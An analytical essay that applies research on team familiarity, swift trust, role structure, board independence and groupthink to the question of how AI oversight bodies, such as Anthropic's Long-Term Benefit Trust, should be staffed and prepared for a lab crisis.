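*Transactive Memory Systems and Hospital Trauma Team Performance*, by Linda Argote, Jeremy Kahn and colleagues, examines the teams that treat severely injured patients on arrival at hospital. Miller reports in *Shared Experience in Trauma Teams Links Directly to Improved Patient Outcomes* that the researchers analysed 121 video recordings of real cases at one trauma centre. According to the University of Pittsburgh's project description, *Transactive memory trauma resuscitation teams*, they planned to code the videos for behaviour that reveals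 transactive memory, then relate that behaviour to the team's makeup and performance.

The researchers found that shared experience helped teams develop transactive memory. Patients of teams with well-developed transactive memory recovered faster, spending on average 1.9 fewer days in intensive care and 3.3 fewer days in hospital than patients of teams with weak transactive memory. The result held after the researchers accounted for injury severity, team size, each member's experience and how busy the department was.

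This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers observed how the teams behaved instead of inferring it from their work history. But 3.3 days is a surprisingly large difference to trace back to the first minutes of treatment, since many other people care for the patient afterwards. Good early decisions could explain it by preventing later complications. Some patients may also have been easier to treat in ways that a severity score misses, which would have made their teams look better coordinated. With 121 cases from one hospital, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

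If transactive memory explains the benefit, overseers may not need years together to get some of it. Miller reports that the researchers suggest either keeping trauma teams together for longer or training staff to learn their colleagues' areas of expertise. Before an emergency, a new trustee could ask each colleague what they know about model testing, security and employment law.

*Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) studied software teams at an Indian firm, where team membership changed from project to project. Teams performed better when their members had worked together more often. Experience in a particular role also helped, but years at the firm did not consistently predict performance. Based on these findings, strategy+business' *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams* advised managers to form teams from people who have worked together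 and to give managers roles in which they have experience.

Under a similar rule for overseers, a member's experience of previous crises on a board or safety committee would count for more than a long career elsewhere. The rule would also lend some support to the view that strangers can perform well when roles are clear, since newcomers can bring role experience.

In *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* (2009), Huckman and Staats found that the combination of a changed task and wide differences in members' experience was associated with worse performance. Familiarity helped such mixed teams in some cases. Anthropic's trustees come from very different careers, and a lab crisis would be a sharp change from their usual business. This suggests that they have more to gain from experience working together than four people with similar careers would, but the evidence is limited because familiarity helped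 only in some cases. The projects studied also lasted months, so the teams had time to recover from a bad start.

### What familiar teams have besides familiarity

Most of this research is observational. The researchers compared how well familiar and unfamiliar teams did but did not decide who worked with whom, so familiar teams may differ from the others in ways that no one measured.

Huckman and Staats describe a fast surgeon who has two dedicated teams, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years. He also uses a single brand of artificial knee and prefers epidurals to general anaesthesia. Huckman and Staats do not present this as a problem, but anyone who compared his operating times with those of a surgeon whose team kept changing would attribute to familiarity the time he saved through standard methods. However, the surgeon says few of his methods would be practical without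 such familiar colleagues. If he is right, familiarity is partly responsible for that saving too, and a statistical adjustment for standard methods would hide some of its effect.

Good performance can also lead to familiarity, because teams that work well are more likely to stay together. This would be a particular problem in any study of overseers. On Anthropic's trust, for example, the members with the longest shared history are those who chose to renew their terms. A trust whose members worked badly together might have high turnover as a result, and unfamiliarity would then look like the cause of its poor performance.

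Better staffing could produce the same pattern. A well-run hospital may have both stable teams and good equipment, and a senior surgeon may be able to insist on the best nurses. This is less of a worry in trauma care, where staff work shifts and patients arrive without warning, so managers can't easily reserve their most familiar teams for the easiest patients. *Variation of in-hospital trauma team staffing* examined 32 resuscitations at one hospital and found 32 different teams, drawn from 101 people. Night shifts could still differ from day shifts in both staff and patients.

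Those 32 teams were not complete strangers, though. They averaged about eight members, and most of the variation was among nurses, radiology technicians and anaesthetists. Across all 32 cases there were only three trauma surgeons and three emergency physicians. An oversight body with an established chair and one or two new members resembles these teams more than it resembles two pilots who have just met, so the airline figures probably overstate how much unfamiliarity would harm its performance.

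Experiments address selection most directly because the experimenter decides who gets experience together. Research on a UC San Diego reading list compared groups whose members had trained together with groups whose members had trained separately, and found that transactive memory accounted for the effect of training on performance. When an experimenter assigns people to groups at random, neither better staffing nor a history of success can explain such a result, so it is more likely that shared experience itself improves performance. However, *Transactive memory in organizational groups* points out that the earlier positive findings came from laboratory groups and groups assembled for a single project. The experiments that best isolate the cause therefore use short, well-defined tasks, which are unlike the work of a board.

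### Speed is easier to measure than judgment

The most consistent benefit of team familiarity in surgery is a shorter operation. Overseers also need to be quick. A committee that spends the first two hours of a crisis working out who should call the company's engineers has two fewer hours to hear from them. Familiarity would be worth having even if it only removed that delay, especially under a deadline such as New York's 72 hours.

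But time saved is a doubtful measure of a committee's performance unless someone also checks what the committee considered. A surgeon who finishes early has completed the same operation, whereas a committee may finish early because it failed to ask for contrary evidence or agreed with a respected colleague too soon.

The other outcomes are closer to measures of judgment, but still not very close. Surgeons can count deaths and complications, and flight instructors can compare a crew's actions with standard procedures. Overseers deciding whether a deceptive model is safe to release may have neither a standard procedure nor a clear result to learn from. The tactical errors in the accidents the NTSB reviewed are the nearest equivalent, since they involved choices that a captain could have defended at the time. But investigators classified those choices as errors knowing that the flight had ended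 in an accident, and the NTSB had no comparable record of poor decisions on flights that landed safely.

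## The view that strangers can perform well when roles are clear

Almost all flights land safely even when the pilots have just met, and hospitals and film companies depend on strangers as heavily as airlines do. Some researchers conclude that people can manage without knowing each other if they have something else to rely on, above all a clear idea of who does what. On this view, Anthropic should worry more about whether all four trustees know what each of them is supposed to do in an emergency than about how many meetings Christopher Stubbs has attended with the others.

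### Trusting the role before the person

Trust usually grows slowly, as people take small risks on each other that work out and then take bigger ones. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) asked how groups that form in a hurry manage without this history. They argued that members rely on *swift trust*, assuming from the start that everyone else is competent and will do their part, because otherwise they would not be in the group. For example, an anaesthetist who has never met the surgeon relies on the medical schools, examiners and hospital managers who put the surgeon in that room, rather than checking the surgeon's qualifications herself.

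Thompson (2014), in *Swift trust*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, explains that trust lets group members concentrate on the problem instead of spending time watching their colleagues and protecting themselves. Time pressure also makes members look for signs that their first impressions were right, so small disappointments rarely break the trust. The same habit can keep them from noticing that a member is incompetent.

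Swift trust is more a theory than a finding. Meyerson and colleagues drew mainly on earlier literature, and Thompson points out that one of their examples, film directors who use the same experts on every project, involves people who already know each other. *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, which presents case studies of people working together by computer from different places and cultures, found that such teams may develop a form of swift trust, but that it seemed "very fragile and temporal". *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* argues that trust formed before people interact and trust built by interacting come from fundamentally different processes. If so, a new committee might be able to rely on clear roles in its first weeks and still benefit just as much from later meetings.

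According to Thompson, swift trust needs a clear goal and a deadline, distinct roles, skills that everyone sees as necessary, and a respected leader who visibly chose the members. A lab crisis has the deadline. Anthropic's trust comes close to meeting the last condition because sitting trustees vote on newcomers, so a majority of Stubbs's colleagues have already judged him fit for the post. But many lab crises combine very high risk with very high mutual dependence, and Meyerson and colleagues did not expect swift trust in those conditions because members would have "too little data for too high stakes".

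### Film crews and hospital pods

A film crew assembles for one production and then breaks up. Bechky (2006), in *Gaffers, Gofers, and Grips*, studied how such crews work and concluded that film projects are much more stable than they look. The people change from one film to the next, but the roles stay much the same. A gaffer (the chief lighting technician) knows roughly what to expect of a grip (who rigs the equipment that supports lights and cameras) on any set. This is *role-based coordination*, which means working together by knowing what each role does, without knowing the person who fills it.

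Standard roles leave some details open, which crews settle as they work. Bechky describes crew members thanking one another enthusiastically, correcting mistakes politely and joking about their roles, which teaches newcomers what others expect. So strangers on a film set still need to talk a good deal, though mostly about the job. A job title alone may not be enough. Bechky and Chung (2017) compare film sets with an equipment manufacturer and argue that coordination also depends on whether the organisation acknowledges each occupation and how far the occupations depend on one another.

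In *Team Scaffolds*, Valentine and Edmondson (2015) measured what happened when a hospital gave strangers more structure. The emergency department, which they call City Hospital, already had clear roles. Any free nurse could take a patient's chart from a counter, do the nursing work and put the chart back for any free resident (a doctor in training), who then left it for any free attending (a senior doctor). Nobody had to wait for a particular partner. But staff later said they often hadn't known who else was treating their patient, and a nurse with a question might have to cross the department and interrupt a doctor.

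The hospital then divided the department into four "pods". Each had its own beds and computers, one attending, one or two residents and usually three nurses. New patients went to the pods in turn. Managers assigned staff to pods more or less at random each shift, and everyone in a pod could change within five hours. The researchers sometimes saw people introduce themselves after working together for an hour.

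Valentine and Edmondson call this arrangement a *team scaffold*, meaning a small set of roles with a boundary around it and shared responsibility for a whole task. The boundary let a nurse see whom to ask by looking around the pod. Because each pod had its own queue of patients, its members could see which job would free a bed soonest and do it first. Belonging to the same pod also made it easier to challenge someone senior. One nurse said staff used to approach doctors timidly, while another said she would now ask, "Where is my doctor?" If a scaffold also made it easier for a new committee member to challenge a confident chief executive, it would provide one of the main benefits of long acquaintance.

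Patients' average time in the department fell by three hours, or nearly 40%, from about eight hours. Deaths in the department and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack did not change significantly, so the extra speed did no obvious harm to patients.

The scaffold's own share of the gain is uncertain. The hospital also standardised nursing assessments, laboratory tests and discharge paperwork, added computer alerts, and trained everyone in a pilot pod for at least one shift. City Hospital had been so slow that a national consortium considered it an outlier, which left plenty of room for improvement. The pods also made staff a little more familiar with each other, because the average staff member worked with about 13 partners a day instead of about 17 and shared more patients with each. The researchers link 38% of the time saved to having fewer partners.

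Valentine and Edmondson also compared strangers who had a structure with strangers who lacked one. Their results are a good reason to give near-strangers a structure. But neither group had worked together for years, so the results don't show whether strangers with a structure do as well as long-time colleagues.

### The opening minutes of a swift-starting team

A *swift-starting team* is a group of trained people, often strangers, who must work interdependently as soon as they meet. In *Crisis-Ready Teams*, Waller and Kaplan (2024) analysed hundreds of hours of recordings of simulated crises involving flight crews, nuclear control rooms, mine rescuers and emergency department staff. They argue that such teams can prepare for a crisis through how they choose members and how they communicate, especially in the first few minutes.

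The best-known example is United Airlines Flight 232. On 19 July 1989, one of its engines broke apart and disabled the aircraft's hydraulic controls. Dennis Fitch, a passenger who was an instructor on that type of aircraft, went to the cockpit to help. He and the captain, Al Haynes, introduced themselves during the emergency. Fitch worked the throttles of the two remaining engines, the only way left to steer, while the rest of the crew handled the radio and their other tasks. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

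*The Role of Communication Values in Swift Starting Action Teams* (McKinney, Barker and colleagues, 2004) reported that teams express communication values before they communicate effectively about the task and perform well. A captain who tells a new first officer to speak up about anything odd is expressing such a value. McKinney and colleagues used Flight 232 in a 2005 article on how swift-starting teams begin work. One celebrated crew is weak evidence for a general rule, because people chose to study it knowing how well it had done. Flight 232 does show that a stranger can be useful within minutes, at least if he has trained on the same aircraft.

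Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the tone*, observed 18 less exceptional crews, each a pair of pilots, as they prepared for 15 to 20 minutes for a simulated flight. All the pilots held licences, but none had flown as part of a crew before, according to Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Setting the Tone*. The researchers coded each remark by type, such as command, question, answer or disagreement, and used software to find recurring sequences. The crews that went on to fly well had stable patterns of conversation in which each pilot responded to the other.

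Su and colleagues (2017) studied a similar period, when a trauma team is waiting for its patient. Psych Safety's *Crisis-Ready Teams* reports that teams with more balanced conversation before the patient arrived could later coordinate without spelling everything out. Balance meant that everyone had a chance to speak and be heard, though not necessarily for the same amount of time. Teams whose lead physician delivered a monologue to new colleagues performed worse. The chair of an oversight body could make the same mistake by opening an emergency call with a long account of what he thinks the company should do.

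Once an emergency is under way, strangers can also check that they have understood one another. The mine rescue teams that acted fastest used more *closed-loop communication*, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms it. This takes seconds, and people can do it without first spending months working together. It could have helped the two committee members who both voted to "pause" a model but meant different things. If one had read the decision back as "no new customers, but existing customers keep access", the other would have objected at once.

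Psych Safety cautions that this research relies heavily on simulations, in which nobody faces real danger. Eighteen crews is also a small sample. The researchers observed how crews chose to talk rather than assigning them a style, so better pilots may simply be better at conversation. Telling a weaker crew to talk the same way might help much less.

The airline accidents are a harder problem for this view. Pilots have some of the clearest roles in any job, yet the NTSB's incomplete records suggest that crews are more accident-prone on their first day together. That shouldn't happen if clear roles fully replaced acquaintance. Sanger Research Lab's *Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks on Why Rapport Drives High-Stakes Team Performance* (2026) reports that flight crews with stronger rapport, meaning that they liked one another and were well coordinated, did significantly better in complex simulations. This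 suggests that personal relations still matter when everybody's role is clear, but it doesn't prove that long acquaintance is necessary, because strangers can develop rapport quickly.

### Knowing a colleague or knowing the role

Someone who has worked with 50 nurses may work well with a 51st he has never met. Song-Hee Kim, Hummy Song and Melissa Valentine tested this idea in *Learning in Temporary Teams*, using data on 111,491 visits to a hospital emergency department, where 4,572 different pairs of attending physicians and nurses treated the patients. They distinguished team familiarity, measured by the number of cases teammates had shared, from *partner exposure*, the number of different people in a given role someone had worked with. A nurse who has never worked with a particular doctor can still have high partner exposure if she has worked with many others.

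The study isolates causes unusually well because managers scheduled doctors and nurses separately, without trying to match them, and the department assigned patients to teams in rotation. Familiar teams therefore did not get easier patients, and managers did not deliberately keep good teams together. The main outcome was the time from a patient's arrival to the decision to admit or discharge them, which averaged 198 minutes.

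An earlier draft of the study, *Learning Across Hierarchies and Boundaries*, gives the size of each effect. The table converts those estimates into the change associated with a typical difference between staff (one standard deviation) in experience over the previous 12 months. The published version reports effects in the same directions.

| What was higher | Change in time to a decision | On a 198-minute visit |
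|---|---|---|
| Cases shared by this attending and this nurse | 2.5% shorter | 5 minutes faster |
| Number of nurses the resident had worked with | 5.3% shorter | 10 to 11 minutes faster |
| Number of nurses the attending had worked with | 2.0% shorter | 4 minutes faster |
| Number of attendings the resident had worked with | 2.0% longer | 4 minutes slower |
| Number of attendings the nurse had worked with | 1.4% longer | 3 minutes slower |
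| Number of residents the attending had worked with | 1.8% longer | 4 minutes slower |
| Number of residents the nurse had worked with | 2.1% longer | 4 minutes slower |

Knowing a particular colleague helped attendings and nurses, but the draft found no clear benefit for pairs that included a resident. For residents, experience with many nurses mattered more. Song told Knowledge at Wharton that nurses can teach residents informal procedures on the spot, such as how to get a lab report to the attending or whom to call when a machine breaks down. Attendings have more authority and less time to explain. Each also has a personal style, so residents and nurses who work with many attendings may have to keep adjusting.

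The opposite effects for nurses and attendings call for some caution. Residents who had worked with many nurses had nearly always worked with many attendings too (the correlation was 0.94), so the estimates depend on the few residents whose experience was lopsided. Adding the two effects together is safer, and the totals suggest that variety helped residents but slowed nurses. Residents with more experience of both nurses and attendings were about 3.5% faster, while nurses with more experience of both attendings and residents were about 3.5% slower. For attendings, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

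The delay linked to a resident's having worked with many attendings almost disappeared in more structured cases. The draft treated a case as more structured if it involved a laboratory test or a scan, because the result largely determines the next step. This supports the idea that strangers do better when the work makes the next step clear, although it also suggests that they will do worse when it doesn't.

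*Learning Across Hierarchies and Boundaries* also describes earlier research on ambulance crews, in which two paramedics of equal rank work together. Familiarity and exposure to many partners both made those crews more efficient, and exposure helped more. Members of an oversight body resemble the paramedics in being formally equal, but they can learn less from one another. Paramedics all do the same job, whereas a trustee with a background in economics can't copy much from one with a background in physics. The staff who run and test a lab's models may be the nearest equivalent to the nurses, since they know how things get done. If so, a new overseer might learn more from working with many of them than from meeting many directors.

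### What overseers lack

When pilots, nurses or film crews first meet, they have already trained for the same kind of work, follow standard procedures and accept a settled division of labour. Fitch could take over the throttles because he taught people to fly that aircraft. An oversight body might include a central banker, a physicist and a retired general, none of whom learned in their profession how to question an AI developer in an emergency.

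Members of an oversight body may not have different roles. On Anthropic's trust, Bernanke and Stubbs have very different careers but the same position, with one vote each. Nobody can tell from their reputations who should phone the engineers or examine the company's evidence. Swift trust could even do harm if members assume that an eminent colleague has understood a technical report and nobody checks.

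Thompson's review shows what can happen when capable people lack these shared foundations. Canada's missions in Afghanistan combined soldiers with civilians from several government departments. Military staff assumed that some of the civilians were inexperienced because they were young, and some civilians didn't know how educated the officers were. Civilians felt they had to prove themselves before soldiers would listen. Members often didn't know what the other organisations could do, and goals changed or conflicted. Home departments chose the staff, so a leader could not vouch for them.

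One of the most successful of these teams had a military commander who had worked in the civilian department that mattered most. He had also worked with the senior civilian before, and moved that person into the office next to his. Thompson notes that swift trust therefore can't explain their relationship, though their example may have encouraged others to cooperate. The leaders' acquaintance may have helped this team in a way that its role structure did not.

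Valentine and Edmondson note another limit to their findings. Policy or law fixes part of the division of labour between nurses and doctors, and doctors decide on diagnosis and discharge. Pod members had to coordinate quickly but had relatively little need to combine their knowledge into one judgment. Similar structures have had more mixed results in groups that do need to combine knowledge, such as cross-departmental product development teams. Deciding whether a deceptive model is safe to release is much closer to the work of those groups.

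The objection is weaker for incident-response groups. Security engineers, lawyers and outside investigators follow their professions' recognised methods, and most have handled other incidents. An investigator who joins a lab's engineers can start on familiar work without knowing any of them.

### What an oversight body could create for itself

Crisis roles are the easiest thing to create. The hypothetical committee of five could assign the chair to run the call and record decisions, a second member to deal with the lab's engineers, a third to argue against whatever the company proposes, a fourth to track the legal deadlines, and a fifth to keep in touch with anyone outside the company harmed by the event. Each role would need a stand-in, because a part-time member may be on a plane. Members would also have to be willing to leave their roles when the situation changed. Meyerson and colleagues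 thought that trust lasts better in temporary groups whose members can improvise.

A boundary is also easy to set up in advance. Members of a pod could look around to see who was on their team, and a committee could use a fixed call list and one secure channel. Shared responsibility is harder to set up where several bodies have a say. A resident at City Hospital said that nobody else was going to come and see the pod's patients. But Anthropic's trust, its board and its safety committee could each reasonably expect one of the others to take up a problem first. They would have to agree beforehand which of them acts in each kind of crisis, and the company would have to accept the arrangement.

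Overseers could also train together. At City Hospital, trained staff learned a new way of working after a shift or more in the pilot pod. A few days could give overseers a common vocabulary and teach them how the lab tests its models, what its safety rules require and who can shut down a system. A former central banker would still lack the judgment of someone who has spent years testing models, so the committee would need at least one member, or an independent adviser, who can tell whether the company's technical account is sound. OpenAI's committee has Kolter and Christiano for this, while Anthropic's trust would probably have to look outside its members.

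A new body can also agree how its members will work together. *How to build high performing teams*, a Norwegian School of Economics project on student teams, found benefits when teams began by discussing their purpose, their roles and how they would cooperate. Some teams wrote a charter by answering set questions, and others did just as well without the questions. Students with a semester ahead of them are in a very different position from trustees in an emergency, but the exercise takes only an hour or two. The chair could use the same meeting to ask each member what they would want to know first in a crisis, and to establish that the chair speaks last. Crisis teams drawn from several professions may need longer for this than a flight crew does.

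The body can't easily give its members repeated practice. Staff at City Hospital worked an average of 160 days during the study, in a department that treated between 250 and 320 patients a day. They had many chances to find out whether a role made sense and whether other people understood it the same way. An overseer might face only one lab crisis in a term. The committee's five roles could look sensible on paper and still leave out a job that the crisis requires.

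## The view that familiarity compromises overseers, and the case for regular contact

Near-strangers who get little practice together could meet more often. Some critics would expect that to make them worse overseers. They think an overseer's value lies in her distance from the company, because people find it harder to refuse someone they know well. A trustee who has worked closely with a chief executive for years may accept a reassurance that a newcomer would question. If so, Christopher Stubbs's short acquaintance with Anthropic's leaders is an advantage.

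The main worry is *capture*, in which an overseer loses her independence because she has ties to the people she oversees or relies on them. Even without bribery or bad faith, she may come to share the managers' assumptions, value their good opinion, hope to work for them, or depend on them for everything she knows about the company. In a lab crisis, a captured committee could meet promptly, hear a thorough briefing and approve a release without seriously considering whether to refuse.

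### Familiar with whom?

"Familiarity" can mean that members of an oversight body know one another, that they know the company's managers, or that they know people who can check what the managers tell them, such as the lab's safety researchers, outside evaluators and regulators. Research on flight crews and surgical teams concerns how well colleagues know one another. Pilots and surgeons don't have to judge anyone outside the team, so this research can't show how close overseers should be to management. In *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, Tung (2011) similarly discusses small-group dynamics on company boards separately from directors' social ties.

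Distance from managers matters most, because overseers may have to overrule or dismiss them. It matters much less with fellow members, whom the body does not oversee. Safety researchers and evaluators fall in between. They may know what management has left out of a briefing, but the researchers depend on the company for pay and the evaluators depend on it for access to models.

As overseers get to know one another, they tend to get to know management too. If the reported meeting schedule of Anthropic's trustees is right, two trustees who share 50 meetings in a year may also see the company's leaders about 25 times. The trust's familiarity score counts the trustees' meetings with one another but not their contact with management.

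### Ties to the chief executive

The best evidence for keeping overseers at a distance comes from research on company directors. Directors are conventionally considered independent if they have no financial or family ties to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, also counted social ties, such as having attended the same university or come from the same region. At the large American companies they studied, 87% of boards were independent by the conventional definition, but only 62% were still independent when social ties were counted too.

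Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less and tied both their pay and their jobs more closely to performance. The result about jobs is the most relevant to a lab crisis, since a board may have to decide whether its chief executive should stay. Similarly, *Does the Rolodex Matter?* reports that boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance when he and several directors belonged to the same social networks.

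The finding of such leniency in *Does the Rolodex Matter?* held after statistical controls for the chief executive's ability and for the better information that connected directors might have. These controls matter because directors who know a chief executive well may be lenient because they know that the bad results weren't his fault. Well-connected chief executives who did lose their jobs were also more likely to find new and better ones.

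It is harder to tell whether friendly directors protect a chief executive or whether a powerful chief executive brings in friendly directors. *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* found that companies with powerful chief executives were significantly more likely to add outside directors with existing ties to the chief executive. To isolate the effect of the ties, the researchers studied cases where a director died or retired, since these events usually have little to do with company performance. They concluded that the ties themselves lowered the company's value, especially where there were few other checks on the chief executive.

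Managers have had some influence over who oversees Anthropic. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Sitting trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026), which could mean anything from a courtesy call to an effective veto.

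These studies have two limits. First, many of the ties they count are shared backgrounds, and some of the people concerned may barely have known each other. Most of these pairs would score zero on Staats's measure of team familiarity. A board can therefore score low on familiarity and still be too close to its chief executive, and a director who has only met the chief executive many times at work may be less compromised than an old classmate. Second, decisions about pay and dismissal don't closely resemble decisions about a dangerous model. A director who would never vote to remove a friend might still tell him to delay a release by a month.

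### The case for some closeness

Westphal (1999), in *Collaboration in the boardroom*, questioned the assumption that distance always makes a board more effective. He surveyed several hundred chief executives and outside directors and found that social ties between them could improve a company's performance. Those with such ties exchanged advice more often, which drew the board further into the company's affairs.

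An overseer of an AI developer could benefit in the same way. A chief executive who trusts a director may phone her about a worrying test result while he is still unsure what it means. If he expects her to overreact, he may wait until his staff have written a formal report, and by then the company may have announced a launch date. Complete distance from management therefore also has a drawback, because a competent body has to learn of problems in time.

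Westphal's results and the studies of lenient boards are compatible if ties to executives improve a board's advice but weaken its judgment of them. Anthropic's trustees both advise the company's leaders on major decisions, as Kahn notes, and elect the directors who can replace those leaders. Early in a crisis they would want the chief executive to speak freely, but a day later they might have to decide whether to believe him.

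As a compromise, the chair could keep in regular touch with the chief executive while the other members mostly stay away. The others would have fewer personal reasons to go easy on him. But they would hear much of the company's news from a chair who may have come to like him, so they would need another source to check it against.

### A trustee who joined the company

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic's trust on 21 January 2026. In August he left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

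The case shows that a trustee could move straight into a senior job under the managers he had been overseeing. Anthropic's financial rules don't prevent this, because they deal with the interests a trustee has now. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and Anthropic (2026) said when Ben Bernanke joined that the trustees own no shares. But a trustee who thinks he might like to work for Anthropic one day still has a reason to avoid antagonising the people who would hire him.

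Cuéllar's move from the trust to a job at Anthropic does not show that he was lenient. Outsiders don't know how he voted or what he said in meetings. When he joined the trust, he had announced plans to return to Stanford that summer to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme, which suggests he did not then expect to work for Anthropic. He also gave up his seat when he took the job, and Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor in the usual way.

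A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. Cuéllar is one of five people who have left the trust, and the only one known to have gone to Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the company's account of two earlier departures. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with policy work at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US AI Safety Institute.

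Cuéllar's move also gave Anthropic's management someone who knows the trust from the inside. He was a trustee for about 28 weeks, so if the trustees met weekly throughout, he attended up to 28 meetings. He may therefore have attended more of the trust's meetings than Bernanke or Stubbs, who make up half of its present members. This could help the trustees by giving them a former colleague in the company who understands their concerns, but it could equally help the company predict which trustee would object to a plan and which would give way.

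If trustees had to wait a year or two after leaving before they could work for Anthropic, the prospect of a job there would influence them less, however often they met its managers. The waiting period would make recruitment harder, because many people who understand AI well enough to oversee a developer might also want to work for one.

### Groups that stay together too long

Members who know one another well may also become less effective, even if they keep their distance from management. In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, Katz and Allen (1980) tested a common belief among engineers that a group whose membership stays the same for years comes to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field and stops paying attention to outsiders. In the 50 research and development groups they studied, performance rose as members' average time on the project approached a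 year and a half, then levelled off, and had fallen noticeably by five years.

A likely reason, which Katz reported in 1982, is that the longer a group's membership stayed stable, the less its members communicated with important sources of information inside and outside their organisation. This drop was linked to worse technical work. Communication depended more on the group's mix of long-serving and newer members than on how long any individual had been there. This suggests that a veteran in a group with several newcomers may stay better informed than one surrounded by other veterans.

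The groups were not part of an experiment, so stability may not have caused all of the decline. For example, managers might have moved their best engineers to new projects and left others on old ones. Some stable groups also did well, so long service makes staleness more likely but not certain. Katz (1983) set out to learn how those groups did it in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*.

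Five years on a committee involves far less time together than five years in a laboratory. A trustee who spends two hours a week in meetings spends about 500 hours there in five years, roughly what an engineer works in three months. If staleness comes from hours spent together, Anthropic's trustees are decades away from it. It could arrive sooner if it comes from settled habits and expectations, but even the two longest-serving trustees have served together for well under five years.

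Part-time overseers also have some protection that Katz's engineers lacked, because they deal with outsiders every day in their other jobs. But most of those outsiders know little about AI models. Colleagues at a health charity can keep a trustee from becoming narrow-minded in general, but they can't tell him that another lab has found the same kind of deception in its own model.

In *Team familiarity*, a 2022 literature review, Muskat, Anand and colleagues found that most studies link familiarity to better performance and agree that it improves how teams share and use knowledge. In their subtitle, they ask whether familiarity is a boon for routines and a bane for innovation. But they list possible harm to innovative work as a subject for future research, so their review doesn't establish that familiarity hinders innovation.

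Other researchers have found the evidence mixed. In *The curvilinear relationship between team familiarity and team innovation*, Xie, Ji and colleagues (2018) tried to explain the contradictions with a theory about habits. They proposed that the effect of more familiarity depends on how much a team already has. Karthik Ramachandran, who studies product development, told Georgia Tech (2026) that people love working with teammates they know well but that innovation often depends on fresh perspectives. An oversight body needs fresh perspectives most when a crisis doesn't resemble anything its members have discussed before. However, too much shared habit is a remote risk for a group with as many newcomers as Anthropic's trust.

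### Does closeness cause groupthink?

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that groupthink happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives realistically. They dismiss warnings, keep their doubts to themselves and mistake silence for consent. Janis thought closeness was most dangerous when the group was also cut off from outside opinion, had a leader who promoted his own preference, lacked a method for weighing options and was under great stress. A committee in a lab crisis could easily meet all these conditions.

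His best-known example is President Kennedy's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. The invasion failed within days. But Kennedy had been president for less than three months, so the group had hardly worked together in office, although some of his advisers already knew each other. Eighteen months later, many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis, which Janis used as an example of good decision-making. By then they knew one another much better, and they had also changed their methods. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that others would speak freely, and advisers split into smaller groups to criticise competing plans.

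The comparison suggests that procedure matters more than acquaintance, and later tests mostly support this. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) gave groups a crisis to resolve. Some groups were made up of acquaintances and others of strangers, and some leaders encouraged discussion while others pushed their own view. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether members knew one another made no clear difference.

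Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, used historians' accounts to rate the groups in historical cases, including those Janis had used, in a standard way. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted groupthink, but closeness among members and outside threat did not. However, the historians knew how each decision turned out and may have described failed groups less kindly.

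Mullen, Anthony and colleagues (1994), in *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making*, combined earlier experiments and found that groups tended to decide worse when members were close because they liked one another, and better when they were close because they were committed to the task. Committee members who often work through hard cases together are more likely to develop closeness based on the task than members who mostly meet at dinners.

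The evidence that familiarity compromises overseers is therefore much stronger for ties to management than for ties among members. Overseers have good reason to spend more time with one another and with people who can check what the company tells them, and to limit contact with managers to what oversight requires.

### Meetings without management and overlapping terms

Frequent meetings without managers build relationships among members and do little to weaken their independence. If a committee already meets monthly, staying for an hour after the managers leave would take each member 12 hours a year. Members could ask which parts of the briefing they found unconvincing, which is awkward in front of the person who gave it. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic applied to list its shares, requires independent directors to hold regular sessions alone. The rule covers directors, so the trust would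 have to adopt the practice itself.

The studies of flight crews suggest that the first few days of shared work bring most of the benefit, so extra meetings should come soon after someone joins. Six more would double the number that Stubbs has shared with his colleagues, from six to 12, but would add only 8% to the 78 that Shah and Fontaine may have shared. The content of the meetings also matters, because members learn little about who gives way under pressure by listening to routine reports, and more by arguing over a real decision.

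The pilots and surgeons in these studies did not have to stand up to a powerful company, so the benefit for overseers is plausible but unproven. Meeting alone also leaves members without anyone who can answer a technical question. They would do best to hear from the company first, talk among themselves, and then call its managers back.

Overlapping terms protect relationships among members when somebody leaves. Suppose a committee has five members who serve five-year terms, and replaces one each year. Just after a replacement, the members have served zero, one, two, three and four years. The four pairs that include the newcomer have never served together. The other six pairs have served together for a combined ten years, so the average over all ten pairs is one year. This average rises to two years just before the next replacement, then drops back to one.

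| Average years shared per pair | Just after replacement | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|
| One member replaced each year | 1 | 2 |
| All five replaced every five years | 0 | 5 |

Replacing all members at once produces more familiarity on average than overlapping terms do, 2.5 years compared with 1.5. But the members are complete strangers at the start of each term, and by the end the body has reached the age at which Katz and Allen's groups had declined. With overlapping terms, members' average service stays between two and three years, within the period when those groups performed steadily. Overlapping terms take no extra meeting time.

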